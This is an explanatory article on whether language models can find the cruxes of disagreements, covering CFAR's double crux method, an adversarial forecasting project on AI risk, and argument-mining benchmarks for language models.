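# Can language models reliably locate the cruxes of a disagreement?

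## What a crux is, and what it is not

A crux is a belief that a person's conclusion depends on, so that if they changed their mind about it, they would drop or substantially revise the conclusion. The idea is useful because people who disagree often spend their time on points that would not change either person's mind. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning in workshops, built a conversational method around cruxes and published an account of it in 2016. Researchers have since begun to ask whether large language models can find cruxes in what people write and in the models' own reasoning. A model that did this reliably could show people in a dispute which questions to investigate. It might also help people check advice from a system that knows more than they do, because they could focus on the few points that decide the matter.

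### Conclusions, premises and cruxes

An argument has a conclusion, which is the claim a person defends, and premises, which are the claims they state or assume in support of it. Many premises are not cruxes. For example, someone who favours a new railway line for six reasons may give up one of them and still favour the line.

A double crux is a crux for both parties, on which they hold opposite views. LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the writing on the subject, gives the example of two people who disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming. One thinks there are crocodiles in it, the other thinks there are none, and either would change their mind about the lake's safety if they learned they were wrong about the crocodiles.

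CFAR states the conditions more formally. When one person believes A and another denies it, they look for a statement B that the first person believes and the second denies. Learning that B is false must be enough to make the first person give up A, and learning that B is true must be enough to make the second person accept A. In CFAR's example, A is "middle school students should wear uniforms", and B is the claim that uniforms soften class distinctions, since rich and poor pupils can no longer judge one another by their clothes.

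Once two people find B, they both accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A", though they still disagree. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien treats agreement on those if-then statements as the real goal, ahead of agreement on A. Sabien also says that two people disagree if one is 60% confident of a claim and the other is 90% confident. Because confidence comes in degrees, cruxes do too, and it helps to put numbers on them.

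### Ana and Ben

In an invented example, Ana and Ben's town is considering closing its high street to cars. Ana gives 80% to the claim that this would be good for the town, and Ben gives it 25%. They also disagree about two possible effects of the closure, shown here with the view each would hold once they knew the answer.

| | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the street would be good for the town | 80% | 25% | 55 points |
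| Shop takings would fall by more than 5% | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| View of the closure if takings fell that much | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| View of the closure if they did not | 92.5% | 85% | 7.5 points |
| Pollution would fall by more than 10% | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| View of the closure if pollution fell that much | 81% | 28.5% | 52.5 points |
| View of the closure if it did not | 71% | 23.5% | 47.5 points |

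The claim about takings is a double crux. Ana expects takings to hold up, and would drop from 80% to 30% if they fell. Ben expects them to fall, and would rise from 25% to 85% if they held up. The 55-point gap between them would shrink to 20 points if takings fell and to 7.5 if they held up.

Ana and Ben are 60 points apart on pollution, the same as on takings, but settling the pollution question would barely change their views on the closure. The largest change would be Ana's drop from 80% to 71%. She wants the closure mostly for other reasons, and Ben does not think cleaner air would make up for what the town would lose. Even after a year of air measurements with a clear result, they could still be about 50 points apart on the closure.

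Each person's current view must equal the average of the two views they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. For Ana that is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 92.5% = 80%, and for Ben 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 85% = 25%. A person's view therefore changes less if the outcome they think likelier happens. If takings hold up, which Ana expects and Ben doesn't, Ana's view rises by 12.5 points and Ben's by 60.

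Real disputes rarely have a crux as good as Ana and Ben's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week project with 22 people, half of them worried and half sceptical about the chance that AI causes human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. They looked for questions, mostly with answers due by 2030, whose answers would shift their beliefs the most. The best question for bringing the two sides together would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. By comparison, Ana expects the takings figure to narrow her gap with Ben from 55 points to 10, and Ben expects it to narrow the gap to 17.5. The institute suggests that large disagreements may lack a crux this good because, if a single question could settle most of the matter, the two sides would probably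 disagree less already.

### What is easily mistaken for a crux

Ana and Ben have a divergence over pollution. A divergence is a proposition on which two arguments make incompatible claims, whether or not either conclusion depends on it. The term comes from *Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), who used language models to compare what guests on a podcast had said about the risks of AI. They call a divergence a root if it would remain once the others were settled, and derivative if it would disappear along with its root.

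One comparison is between the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers catastrophic risks overstated and manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who considers it impossible to guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. The models found seven divergences, three of which were roots. One of the other four was whether AI safety is more like the steady improvement of turbojets or the search for a perpetual motion machine. The models classified it as derivative because it would disappear if the two men agreed on whether AI will become powerful gradually.

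Even a root need not be a crux. In this analysis, LeCun reaches his conclusion by three parallel routes, and only one of them uses his claim that countermeasures have always followed new technology. He could concede that claim to Yampolskiy and perhaps keep his conclusion because of the other two. Koçak and colleagues test whether one divergence depends on another, but not whether either speaker would change his mind.

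A talking point is a reason someone gives for a view that does not depend on it. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky describes people who said they dismissed his ideas about superintelligence because he had no PhD. He suspected that they had rejected the ideas on first hearing because they sounded strange, and had cited the missing degree later to justify this. His evidence is an anecdote about Eric Drexler, who met the same objection to his nanotechnology proposals, spent six years working out the technical details and earned a doctorate for it. Yudkowsky never heard that the critics had changed their minds. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, defines a "true rejection" as a person's crux for rejecting a view. An objection is not a true rejection if the critic would still reject the view after the objection was fully answered.

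Ben might complain that the council consulted residents for only two weeks. If a longer consultation would leave him at 25%, the complaint is a talking point, even if he means it. Sabien notes that people trying to win an argument may bury their real crux among eleven supporting points, sometimes without realizing it. The topics that a whole debate keeps returning to may not be cruxes either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the near-term economic effects of AI and progress in many AI capabilities, both much discussed, did not look like strong cruxes.

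Restatements are harder to rule out because they pass the test. Eli Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* describes how a facilitator can lead two people to a double crux. In a comment on the post, someone who had practised the steps in one of Tyre's training sessions reported a disappointing result. The dispute was whether advertising does more harm than good, and the crux was how bad the bad parts of advertising are. A change of mind about that would have changed the conclusion, but it was nearly the same question. For Ana and Ben, "the harm to the town would outweigh the benefit" is a similarly empty crux. CFAR's remedy is to prefer a B that is more concrete than A and closer to something a person could check.

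Other statements pass the test but are useless because the parties don't disagree about them. Tyre's *A taxonomy of Cruxes* gives the example that school uniforms eat people. Nearly every supporter of uniforms would change sides if they learned this was true, so it technically counts as a crux for them, but nobody believes it. A model asked to list cruxes could produce any number of these, which is a good reason to require that the parties disagree about the statement. Tyre also points out that many cruxes settle the question in only one direction. A company's owner will refuse a project that would bankrupt it, but still has to decide whether to go ahead with one that wouldn't.

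Some conclusions have no single crux. A person might leave a job to start a business only if the new work would be more fulfilling and the family would not suffer financially. The crux is then both conditions together. CFAR also recognizes that someone might have eight considerations, any five of which would be enough to support a conclusion. A method that must return one sentence will misdescribe that person's reasoning.

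A crux also does not have to be the reason someone came to hold a view. Tyre distinguishes causal cruxes, which lead back to that reason, from evidential cruxes, which serve as a proxy for testing the view. In another conversation about advertising, one man said he would change his mind if he found that beer commercials did not destroy value. He chose beer commercials because he felt surest about them, not because they had led him to his opinion. The percentages for Ana and Ben do not show this difference. Ana may like the closure because she thinks trade will hold up, or she may think trade will hold up because she already likes the closure. If takings fell, she would lose her reason for liking the closure in the first case, but in the second she would still have whatever originally persuaded her.

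### The kinds of premise that divide people

Koçak and colleagues sort premises into five kinds. Each could divide Ana and Ben.

- Present facts state what is or was the case: "most customers on the high street already arrive on foot."
- Forecasts state what will happen: "two more shops will shut by next summer."
- Causal premises state that one thing produces, prevents or changes another: "less passing traffic means fewer impulse purchases."
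- Definitions fix what a word covers: "a street that still admits taxis is not closed to cars."
- Values, which Koçak and colleagues call evaluative premises, state what is good or bad: "a quiet street is worth some lost trade."

The line between categories is not always clear. "Shop takings would fall by more than 5%" is a forecast if it only predicts next year's figures, and a causal claim if it means that the closure would cause the fall. *Why They Disagree* also offers only one way to classify disagreements. *TruthSplit* (2026), which describes a system that analyses an argument from several perspectives, uses four categories: conflicts of value, differences of definition, gaps between assumptions, and differences of priority among people who share the same values. If Ana and Ben both care about quiet and trade but rank them differently, *TruthSplit* would class their disagreement as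 one of priority, while Koçak and colleagues would class it as one of values.

What people can do about a disputed premise depends on its kind. Koçak and colleagues suggest that accumulating evidence will shift forecasts and that research can narrow causal disputes, whereas disputes over definitions and values call for translation, reframing or negotiation. But a premise's kind does not determine whether it is a crux. Ana and Ben's claims about takings and pollution are of the same kind, yet only the one about takings matters much to either of them.

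### Three senses of the word

Studies of language models use "crux" in three senses, and a model's score for finding cruxes in one sense is not evidence that it can find them in the others.

In CFAR's sense, a crux is whatever would change a particular person's mind. Ana's cruxes are facts about Ana, so the most direct way to check them is to ask her, although people can be wrong about themselves. Sabien grants that someone may discover they had other, unstated reasons only after seeing a supposed crux refuted.

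In a second sense, a crux is a place where two texts contradict each other. Koçak and colleagues search for such places and call them divergences. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) uses "crux" in a similar sense. In that paper, a model answers the same question many times, giving its reasoning each time. A crux is a sub-question on which these answers, called rollouts, differ and whose answer may have altered the conclusion. A belief that every rollout shares is therefore not a crux. For example, when a model forecasts whether an airline will go bankrupt, it may make the same assumption about the airline's cash in every rollout. Even if the whole forecast depends on that assumption, it is a crux only in CFAR's sense.

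The remaining sense comes from forecasting, where a crux is a future event that would change a prediction, even if nobody disagrees about that prediction. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of whether the United States will enter a recession within two years. "Will investment in AI data centers plateau or contract in the next six months?" is a good crux by its standard because it is specific, will have a definite answer and bears directly on the economy. "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" is a poor one because it is too vague to resolve. *CruxBench* scores a crux by its value of information (VOI), which is roughly how much its answer reduces uncertainty about the main question, and uses prediction market prices to measure the change in belief.

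The high street example shows how the senses of "crux" differ. A model that compared Ana's and Ben's letters to the local paper could correctly report that they contradict each other on pollution without finding anything that would change either person's mind. A government grant for a new car park at the edge of town might raise both of their estimates by 20 points, which would make it an excellent crux for a forecaster but leave the two of them as far apart as before. If Ben's real objection is that a town owes its shopkeepers protection, that value is a crux in CFAR's sense, but *CruxBench* can't reward a model for finding it because no event will settle it.

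To find the crux between Ana and Ben, we must therefore first decide which sense of "crux" we mean. A model can imitate the ways people look for cruxes in conversation. If it has only Ana's and Ben's letters, it must extract each side's conclusion and premises, recover the premises neither wrote down, and compare the two arguments to list where they conflict and over what kind of claim. These conflicts are candidate cruxes. Someone still has to estimate how much resolving each candidate would change Ana's and Ben's views, and check that estimate with them, before a judge who knows less than either can use it to decide between them.

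## How people look for cruxes together

Two people who can talk to each other are better placed to find their cruxes than someone who can only read their letters, because each can say what would change their own mind. In an ordinary argument, each person instead guesses which of the other's reasons matter and attacks those, while trying not to reveal which of their own are worth attacking. In double crux, CFAR's conversational method, both people volunteer what would change their minds.

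### The method step by step

Sabien gives five steps.

1. Find a disagreement, even if it is only about how confident to be.
2. Make it concrete. The two people define their terms and pick a specific case. Instead of discussing whether you should be more outgoing, they discuss whether you should have said hello to Steve in the office yesterday morning.
3. Look for a double crux. Each person lists their own cruxes and they compare lists, or they search aloud, saying what they believe, why, and what would make them stop believing it.
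4. Test the candidate. Both people imagine themselves on each side of it, put it as an if-then statement, and notice any hesitation about whether that statement is true.
5. Repeat, with the crux as the new disagreement, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Some disputes end at the second step. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but he later found that they meant anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Similarly, Ana may have pictured a high street with buses and Ben one without them.

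If they still disagree, they write their lists. Ana's might include takings and air quality, and Ben's takings and deliveries. Takings are on both lists, so they test that one first. Ben imagines reading a report that takings held up. If he thought "yes, but by then every shop will be a café", takings would not be his real crux, and they would repeat the process.

Sabien counts the conversation as progress even if they run out of time, or if they settle the crux but one of them still hasn't changed their view of the closure. This is kind to beginners, but it makes the method hard to test, because almost no outcome counts as failure.

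The method also depends on good faith, which Sabien defends with an analogy. If 70% of the marbles in a bag are black, guessing black on every draw will be right 70% of the time, while guessing white 30% of the time will lower that to 58%. Since most people mostly mean well, Sabien argues, we should assume good faith of everyone unless there is clear evidence against it. The analogy treats wrongly trusting someone and wrongly distrusting them as equally harmful, but they aren't in, for example, a negotiation with someone who will exploit whatever you reveal. Sabien accepts that people sometimes need to play to win, and that double crux may be the wrong tool when time is short or the relationship is strained.

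The third step, searching for cruxes, comes with the least instruction. In the original essay on the method, Sabien called it the weakest part of CFAR's teaching and said it involved some magic the instructors had not yet identified. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use software to find cruxes, because the third step makes up most of that work.

### The evidence that it works

CFAR's handbook says that double crux has "yet to receive formal study". The evidence is mostly testimony, much of it from an argument on LessWrong in 2017. Sabien wrote there that CFAR had taught the method to several hundred people at workshops, and to well over a thousand counting short courses. Many had been surprised by how often they found a double crux. CFAR had dropped other classes that weren't worth keeping, but had kept this one. Sabien also acknowledged that many graduates had struggled with the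 method and left without a useful tool.

Lewis (2017), who had started the argument with *Contra double crux*, was not persuaded by these numbers. People who choose to attend a workshop, pay a four-figure sum for it and enjoy the company will probably speak well of it whether or not the technique works, just as complementary medicine can have satisfied customers.

A CFAR instructor who had spent a year developing double crux agreed with much of Lewis's criticism. The instructor had seen the method resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between CFAR staff, who knew it very well. Most of the value seemed to come from using parts of the method in ordinary conversation, such as asking yourself what would change your mind.

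It is also unclear how much looking for cruxes helps, because people who define their terms, cooperate and are willing to change their minds will probably disagree more productively with or without it. Lewis thinks these habits account for all of the benefit. The workshop reports cannot separate the two effects. To do that, someone would have to train two groups in the habits, teach only one of them to look for cruxes, and compare their conversations.

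### Beliefs that have no single crux

Lewis's main objection is that double cruxes are rare. On questions such as whether God exists or whether Britain's top rate of tax should rise, a thoughtful person's view rests on many considerations, and losing any one of them makes little difference to that view.

Suppose that Cara, another resident, also gives the high street closure 80%, but for six independent reasons of equal weight, without which she would be at 50%. Each reason multiplies her odds by about 1.26, so together they raise her odds from 1:1 to 4:1. If she gives up one reason, she drops to 76%. If she learns that it counts just as strongly against the closure, she drops to 72%. She would drop to 50% only if three of the six reasons were reversed like this. No single reason is therefore much of a crux for Cara, and she isn't being evasive when she says so.

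The CFAR instructor replied that a long list of reasons can still depend on one assumption. Someone might have many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks, school experiments and trust in science. None of these would matter if the person learned they were on the moon. Cara's six reasons might all assume that the traffic won't move to the next street. She is unlikely to mention this, because people seldom state what they take for granted.

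The two sides also had different kinds of disputes in mind. The instructor found cruxes most often when people with similar goals disagreed about what to do, while Lewis was thinking of old questions in philosophy and politics. The instructor gave one real example. Its double crux was whether open borders would leave immigration to the United States at about its present level, and the two people settled it with published statistics and a rough estimate. Sabien would value the method highly if people could find double cruxes in 40–70% of disagreements, but neither side had counted how often people find them.

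One person's crux may not be a crux for the other. Lewis had a bet with Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety, was doing good research. Losing would have changed Lewis's mind substantially, but Lewis saw no reason to expect the same of Shulman. The instructor accepted this and said that a crux for one person is often enough to move a conversation forward.

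Lewis prefers the way good philosophers argue. Each offers the considerations that matter most to them, starting with those most likely to shift someone's view, and they move on when a topic stops being productive. They may even skip a perfect double crux. A utilitarian and a Kantian might disagree about euthanasia purely because of their moral theories, but neither is likely to abandon a moral theory in one conversation, so they discuss something they hold less firmly. Sabien thought about 85% of this was already part of double crux, while Lewis put the overlap at 25%. Either way, the belief that would most change a conclusion can differ from the belief most likely to change, so anyone who asks a model for "the crux" should say which they want.

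### Restatements, inferences and silence

A reader of Sabien's original essay objected that if B implies A, and not-B implies not-A, then A and B are equivalent, so it is hard to see how B could explain anything. But they are equivalent only given everything else the person believes, and B can be easier to check than A. Ben can add up the shops' takings, but he can't directly measure whether the closure is good for the town. A restatement of A is no easier to check than A itself. The person whose conversation about advertising ended in a restatement thought it would have helped to find several cruxes and continue with the most substantial one.

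People can also agree on a premise but disagree about what follows from it. Ana and Ben might both expect takings to fall by 8%, yet disagree about whether the town could live with that. In a LessWrong discussion, someone who had disagreed with a friend about whether to host a party described their argument as "A; if A then B; therefore B". They could have looked for a crux in either A or the step from A to B. Searching only for disputed facts would miss a crux in that step.

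The other friend was unenthusiastic about the party but had no particular reason to oppose it, and so had no crux to offer. If someone asks whether they should quit their job to sell balloons in Guatemala, most of us could only reply that we don't see why they would. In these cases, the person with the unusual proposal has to explain it before the other can say what would change their mind.

Some people have a crux but would rather not reveal it. Sabien warns in the original essay that an angry opponent who is asked for their underlying reasons will suspect a trap. One LessWrong user, after watching many arguments on the site go nowhere, suspected that people there did not want to reveal their cruxes. Another replied that the idea of a crux fits fewer disagreements than its supporters think. An outsider can't easily tell which user is right, because someone who hides a crux and someone who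 has none can give the same vague answer.

Sometimes neither person knows enough to find the crux. A reader of the handbook chapter compared some double crux conversations to people who know no medicine debating whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. They searched their own beliefs for something to test when they should have read a textbook.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk gave people much more help than a workshop can. It was an adversarial collaboration. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe this method in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the full account of the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They also published an article on it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025),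 in the journal *Risk Analysis*.

The project followed a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, failed to persuade each other about the risk of extinction. Some readers blamed a lack of serious engagement, so the institute ran the project in April and May 2023. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

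The sceptics began with a reading list on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. The two summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when the online discussion turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The participants and researchers together came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of the best into precise questions and developed four for closer study. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the 33 and about an hour on each of the four. They estimated how likely a "yes" was and how likely an AI catastrophe by 2100 would be if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated what each person's forecast would be if the answer was "no".

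After eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median had fallen from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall was due to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited the reaction of policymakers and the public to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like an argument, which was a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived.

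Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lack of movement. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched that group's own arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' list left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Some participants also felt that the other group had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call the overall match moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the main cause, but they allow that understanding may go deeper than the ability to summarize.

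The table shows four of the questions, all with answers due by 2030. "Risk" is the median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2100. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Question | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of "yes" | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
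| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Will the median superforecaster put extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Will experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row don't have to fit together as one person's would.

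The question about evaluators was the best one for bringing the sides together, but it would close only about 5% of the gap in expectation. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, but only to 1%.

The two groups disagree about what a "yes" to the alignment question would imply. Both gave a "yes" a 5% chance, so a list of contested predictions would leave the question out. But a "yes" would almost eliminate the concerned group's worry and would not change the median sceptic's view.

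The two groups' top five questions had almost nothing in common. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment, and the sceptics' were mostly about lethal technologies and whether AI systems would seek power. The one similarity was that each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. These questions pass the test for a crux, but they are close to restatements of the disagreement. If superforecasters became worried about AI, other superforecasters would want to know why, and the reason would be the more useful crux.

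### Why the near-term questions did so little

Rosenberg and colleagues offer several explanations. Events before 2030 may provide too little evidence about the rest of the century, or the project may have missed the best questions. Arithmetic also limits how likely the sceptics can consider a large rise in their own estimates. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of learning something that raises it to 1%, because that possibility alone would put their average estimate above 0.1%.

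The two sides may also read the same question differently. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic imagines a minor incident that only technically counts. Their forecasts of what follows from a "yes" would then differ partly because they have different events in mind.

The wording of a question made a difference even when people agreed that its topic was important. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems with different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and their own survival. But the question of whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of this by 2030 had no informational value for the median person in either group. One concerned participant said that such examples would not be very difficult to produce. The question about evaluators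 was on a similar topic and was one of the strongest in the project.

The project was better at locating the disagreement than at finding a way to settle it. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and gave less weight to long theoretical arguments.

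Other adversarial collaborations have also rarely ended with one side adopting the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% reported a change and 24% reported none. Another 41% gave answers it classed as complicated, often because the collaboration had shown when each side's theory held.

### What to expect of a model

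The AI project suggests a realistic standard for a language model on such a dispute. Skilled and motivated people, with paid time and moderators, learned to summarize each other's arguments well but still found no near-term question that would settle the matter. So a model that summarizes both sides accurately hasn't shown that it can find their cruxes. If it confidently names one question for 2030 that would resolve the whole dispute, it is more likely to be wrong about what would change people's minds than to have found a question they missed.

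A language model could still find a better question than people did, and the institute invited readers to try. To test a new question, one could ask people on both sides for the same forecasts and see whether it closes more than 5% of the gap between them.

For some disputes, the right answer will be a separate list of cruxes for each side and a statement that nothing expected soon would bring the sides together. A test that requires one shared crux for every dispute would mark that answer wrong and reward a model for inventing a shared crux.

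## Extracting each side's argument from text

When nobody can question the people who disagree, a language model must first work out from their writing alone what each of them is arguing. Argument mining does this by automatically extracting claims, premises and the links between them from text. Researchers often draw the result as an argument map, a diagram of claims and the reasons for and against them.

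### From a letter to a map

Suppose Ben writes this letter to the local paper:

> I was born above the old bakery. The council should not close the high street to cars. The shops would lose trade, because most of their customers drive here. The air might be a little cleaner, but clean air won't help a street full of empty shops. And the council gave residents only two weeks to respond.

A program that extracts the argument from this letter has to find the passages that belong to the argument, label each one, and mark which ones support or attack others. It should find six passages, leaving out the sentence about the bakery because that sentence gives no reason for anything, although some readers might take it as a claim to know the street well.

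| | Passage | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The council should not close the high street to cars | Conclusion | |
| 2 | The shops would lose trade | Claim | Supports 1 |
| 3 | Most of their customers drive here | Premise | Supports 2 |
| 4 | The air might be a little cleaner | Claim | Attacks 1 |
| 5 | Clean air won't help a street full of empty shops | Premise | Attacks the step from 4 to 1 |
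| 6 | The council gave residents only two weeks to respond | Claim | Supports 1 |

The labels follow a common convention in argument mining, where a "claim" is a main point for or against the conclusion and a "premise" is a reason given for a claim.

In passage 5, Ben accepts that the air might be cleaner but denies that this counts in favour of the closure. Argumentation theorists call this an undercut, because it attacks an inference. If Ben had said that the air would be no cleaner, his reply would have been a rebuttal, an attack on passage 4 itself.

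Passages 2 and 6 are independent reasons, since Ben could withdraw either one and still offer the other. Passage 3 supports passage 2 only if drivers would not come some other way, which Ben leaves unsaid.

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) breaks the work of drawing this map into smaller questions instead of having a model do it in one go. The system asks one of OpenAI's GPT models to list the passages and pick out the conclusion. It then asks which passages support or attack the conclusion, which ones support or attack those, and so on until none are left. With Ben's letter, it should start from passage 1, attach 2, 4 and 6 to it, and then attach 3 to 2 and 5 to 4. A later step checks whether each attack is an undercut, and should move passage 5's attack from passage 4 to the link between 4 and 1.

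### Do maps help people reason?

People drew diagrams like this long before computers could. In 1913 the American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore published charts that connected each piece of evidence in a trial to the facts it was supposed to prove. In 1958 the philosopher Stephen Toulmin separated the data someone offers for a claim from the warrant, the general rule that justifies moving from the data to the claim. In Ben's letter, the data are that customers drive, and the unstated warrant is that drivers who can't park outside will shop elsewhere.

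Software later made argument maps easier to draw and collect. Most recent work on argument mining relies on a corpus that Stab and Gurevych presented in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016). They wanted to build tools that give students feedback on their writing, so they took 402 essays from an online forum and marked 6,089 passages as conclusions, claims or premises, along with the links between them.

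Some evidence suggests that drawing argument maps improves reasoning. In a 2018 paper, Simon Cullen and colleagues studied Princeton undergraduates who spent a 12-week seminar mapping arguments from philosophy papers. These students improved about 0.7 standard deviations more on the logical reasoning part of the US law school admission test than students who did not take the seminar. However, the students were not randomly assigned, and the seminar also included weekly individual feedback, so mapping may not explain the whole difference.

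Those students drew their own maps, and reading one drawn by a model may help less. Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2026), in *ARGSBASE*, describe a tool in which a person discusses a question with several language models while another model keeps a running map. All 12 people who tried it said it helped them consider several perspectives. But the trial had no comparison group and didn't test their reasoning, so it can only show that people liked the tool. One participant found the map harder to understand than the tool's written summaries.

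### How far people agree on a map

Two careful readers may map the same letter differently, and a model can't match both. Agreement between human annotators is therefore the yardstick for a model's score. Researchers usually report it as kappa, or the similar measure alpha, which corrects for the agreement people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

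A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance makes a large difference when a label is rare. Stab and Gurevych's three annotators agreed 99.6% of the time on whether one passage attacked another. But they marked an attack in only 0.9% of pairs, so they would have agreed about 98% of the time by chance, and their kappa was 0.74.

For the 80 essays that all three annotators labelled, their agreement (kappa) was 0.88 for conclusions, 0.83 for premises and 0.64 for claims. When one annotator called something a claim, another called it a premise 31% of the time. The annotators of *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a collection of brochures in Switzerland's national languages, also disagreed mainly about claims and premises, and much less about whether a passage was part of an argument.

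Annotators find it hard to agree on links between passages. Kappa for support links in the essays was 0.71, but when one annotator marked a support link, another saw no link between the same two passages 39% of the time. They disagreed most in paragraphs with several claims or long chains of reasons.

Student essays are also tidier than most arguments. *End-to-End Argument Mining for Discussion Threads Based on Parallel Constrained Pointer Architecture* (2018) reports that annotators marking links within single posts in online discussions reached a kappa of only 0.42 in their first round, though a revised procedure improved agreement. If Ana and Ben had argued in a comment thread, people would have had trouble agreeing on what supported what, so it would be unfair to expect a model to find the one correct map.

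### How language models compare

Language models are about as good as people at spotting claims, at least in research papers. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to vote on whether each of 60 sentences contained a claim, such as that one method outperforms another. The vote matched the human majority with a kappa of 0.82, compared with 0.81 between the least consistent of three human annotators and the other two. The sample was small, and the models tended to find more claims in a sentence than people did.

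Deciding which side a passage supports is harder. *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on passages already extracted from longer texts, so the models did not have to find the arguments themselves. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, correctly labelled 91.9% of arguments from debate websites as for or against a position.

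GPT-5.2's accuracy was 78.0% on the UKP corpus, which contains sentences about eight controversial topics. Each sentence is labelled as an argument for, an argument against, or no argument, and a program that always chose "no argument" would score about 56%. Pietroń and colleagues give the human annotators' agreement as a kappa of 0.72. If GPT-5.2 used the three labels about as often as the annotators did, its accuracy corresponds to a kappa of about 0.62. Asking each model the same question in four wordings and taking a vote raised accuracy to 80.4% for GPT-5.2 and to 82.1% for gpt-oss-120b, a smaller open model. On the same assumption, 82.1% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.69.

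Some of GPT-5.2's apparent mistakes were errors in the original labels. An annotator re-examined 442 sentences about abortion where the model's answer differed from the label, and judged the model correct on 87 of them. Correcting those labels would raise the model's accuracy on abortion from about 78% to 82%. A full check would also have to look for wrong labels among the answers marked correct.

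Some of the models' real mistakes would mislead anyone looking for cruxes. The models often misread sentences in which the writer grants a point before making the main one, with a word such as "but" or "however". For example, gpt-oss-120b misclassified a sentence that began with support for the Second Amendment and went on to demand action on guns. Ben's sentence about clean air has the same form, and a model that mistook his concession for his view would credit him with an argument for the closure.

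The models also seemed to rely on what people usually say about a topic. On the death penalty, 43% of the errors by three leading models were neutral sentences that they labeled as arguments against it. A model that does this might give us the standard case against closing a street to cars instead of Ben's own.

Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, gave models the more realistic task of both finding and labelling the passages. They trained models to copy out a text and insert tags around each claim and premise. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

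An eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 scored 0.893 on Stab and Gurevych's essays, slightly above the 0.886 for human annotators. But the model sometimes miscopied the essay, and the scoring ignored words that no longer lined up with the original. When the researchers realigned the texts and counted more of those words, the score fell to 0.845. That is below the 0.867 of Stab and Gurevych's own system, which is about a decade older and used hand-designed features, although the two scoring methods are not identical.

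The same model scored 0.709 on transcripts of US presidential debates and 0.562 on informal web discussions. Messy writing probably explains part of the drop, but the web corpus also has only 733 labelled passages for training, compared with 6,089 in the essays. Without training for the task, the models Elguendouze and colleagues tested scored below 0.23. These models were small and fairly old, and stronger ones would probably do much better from a prompt alone.

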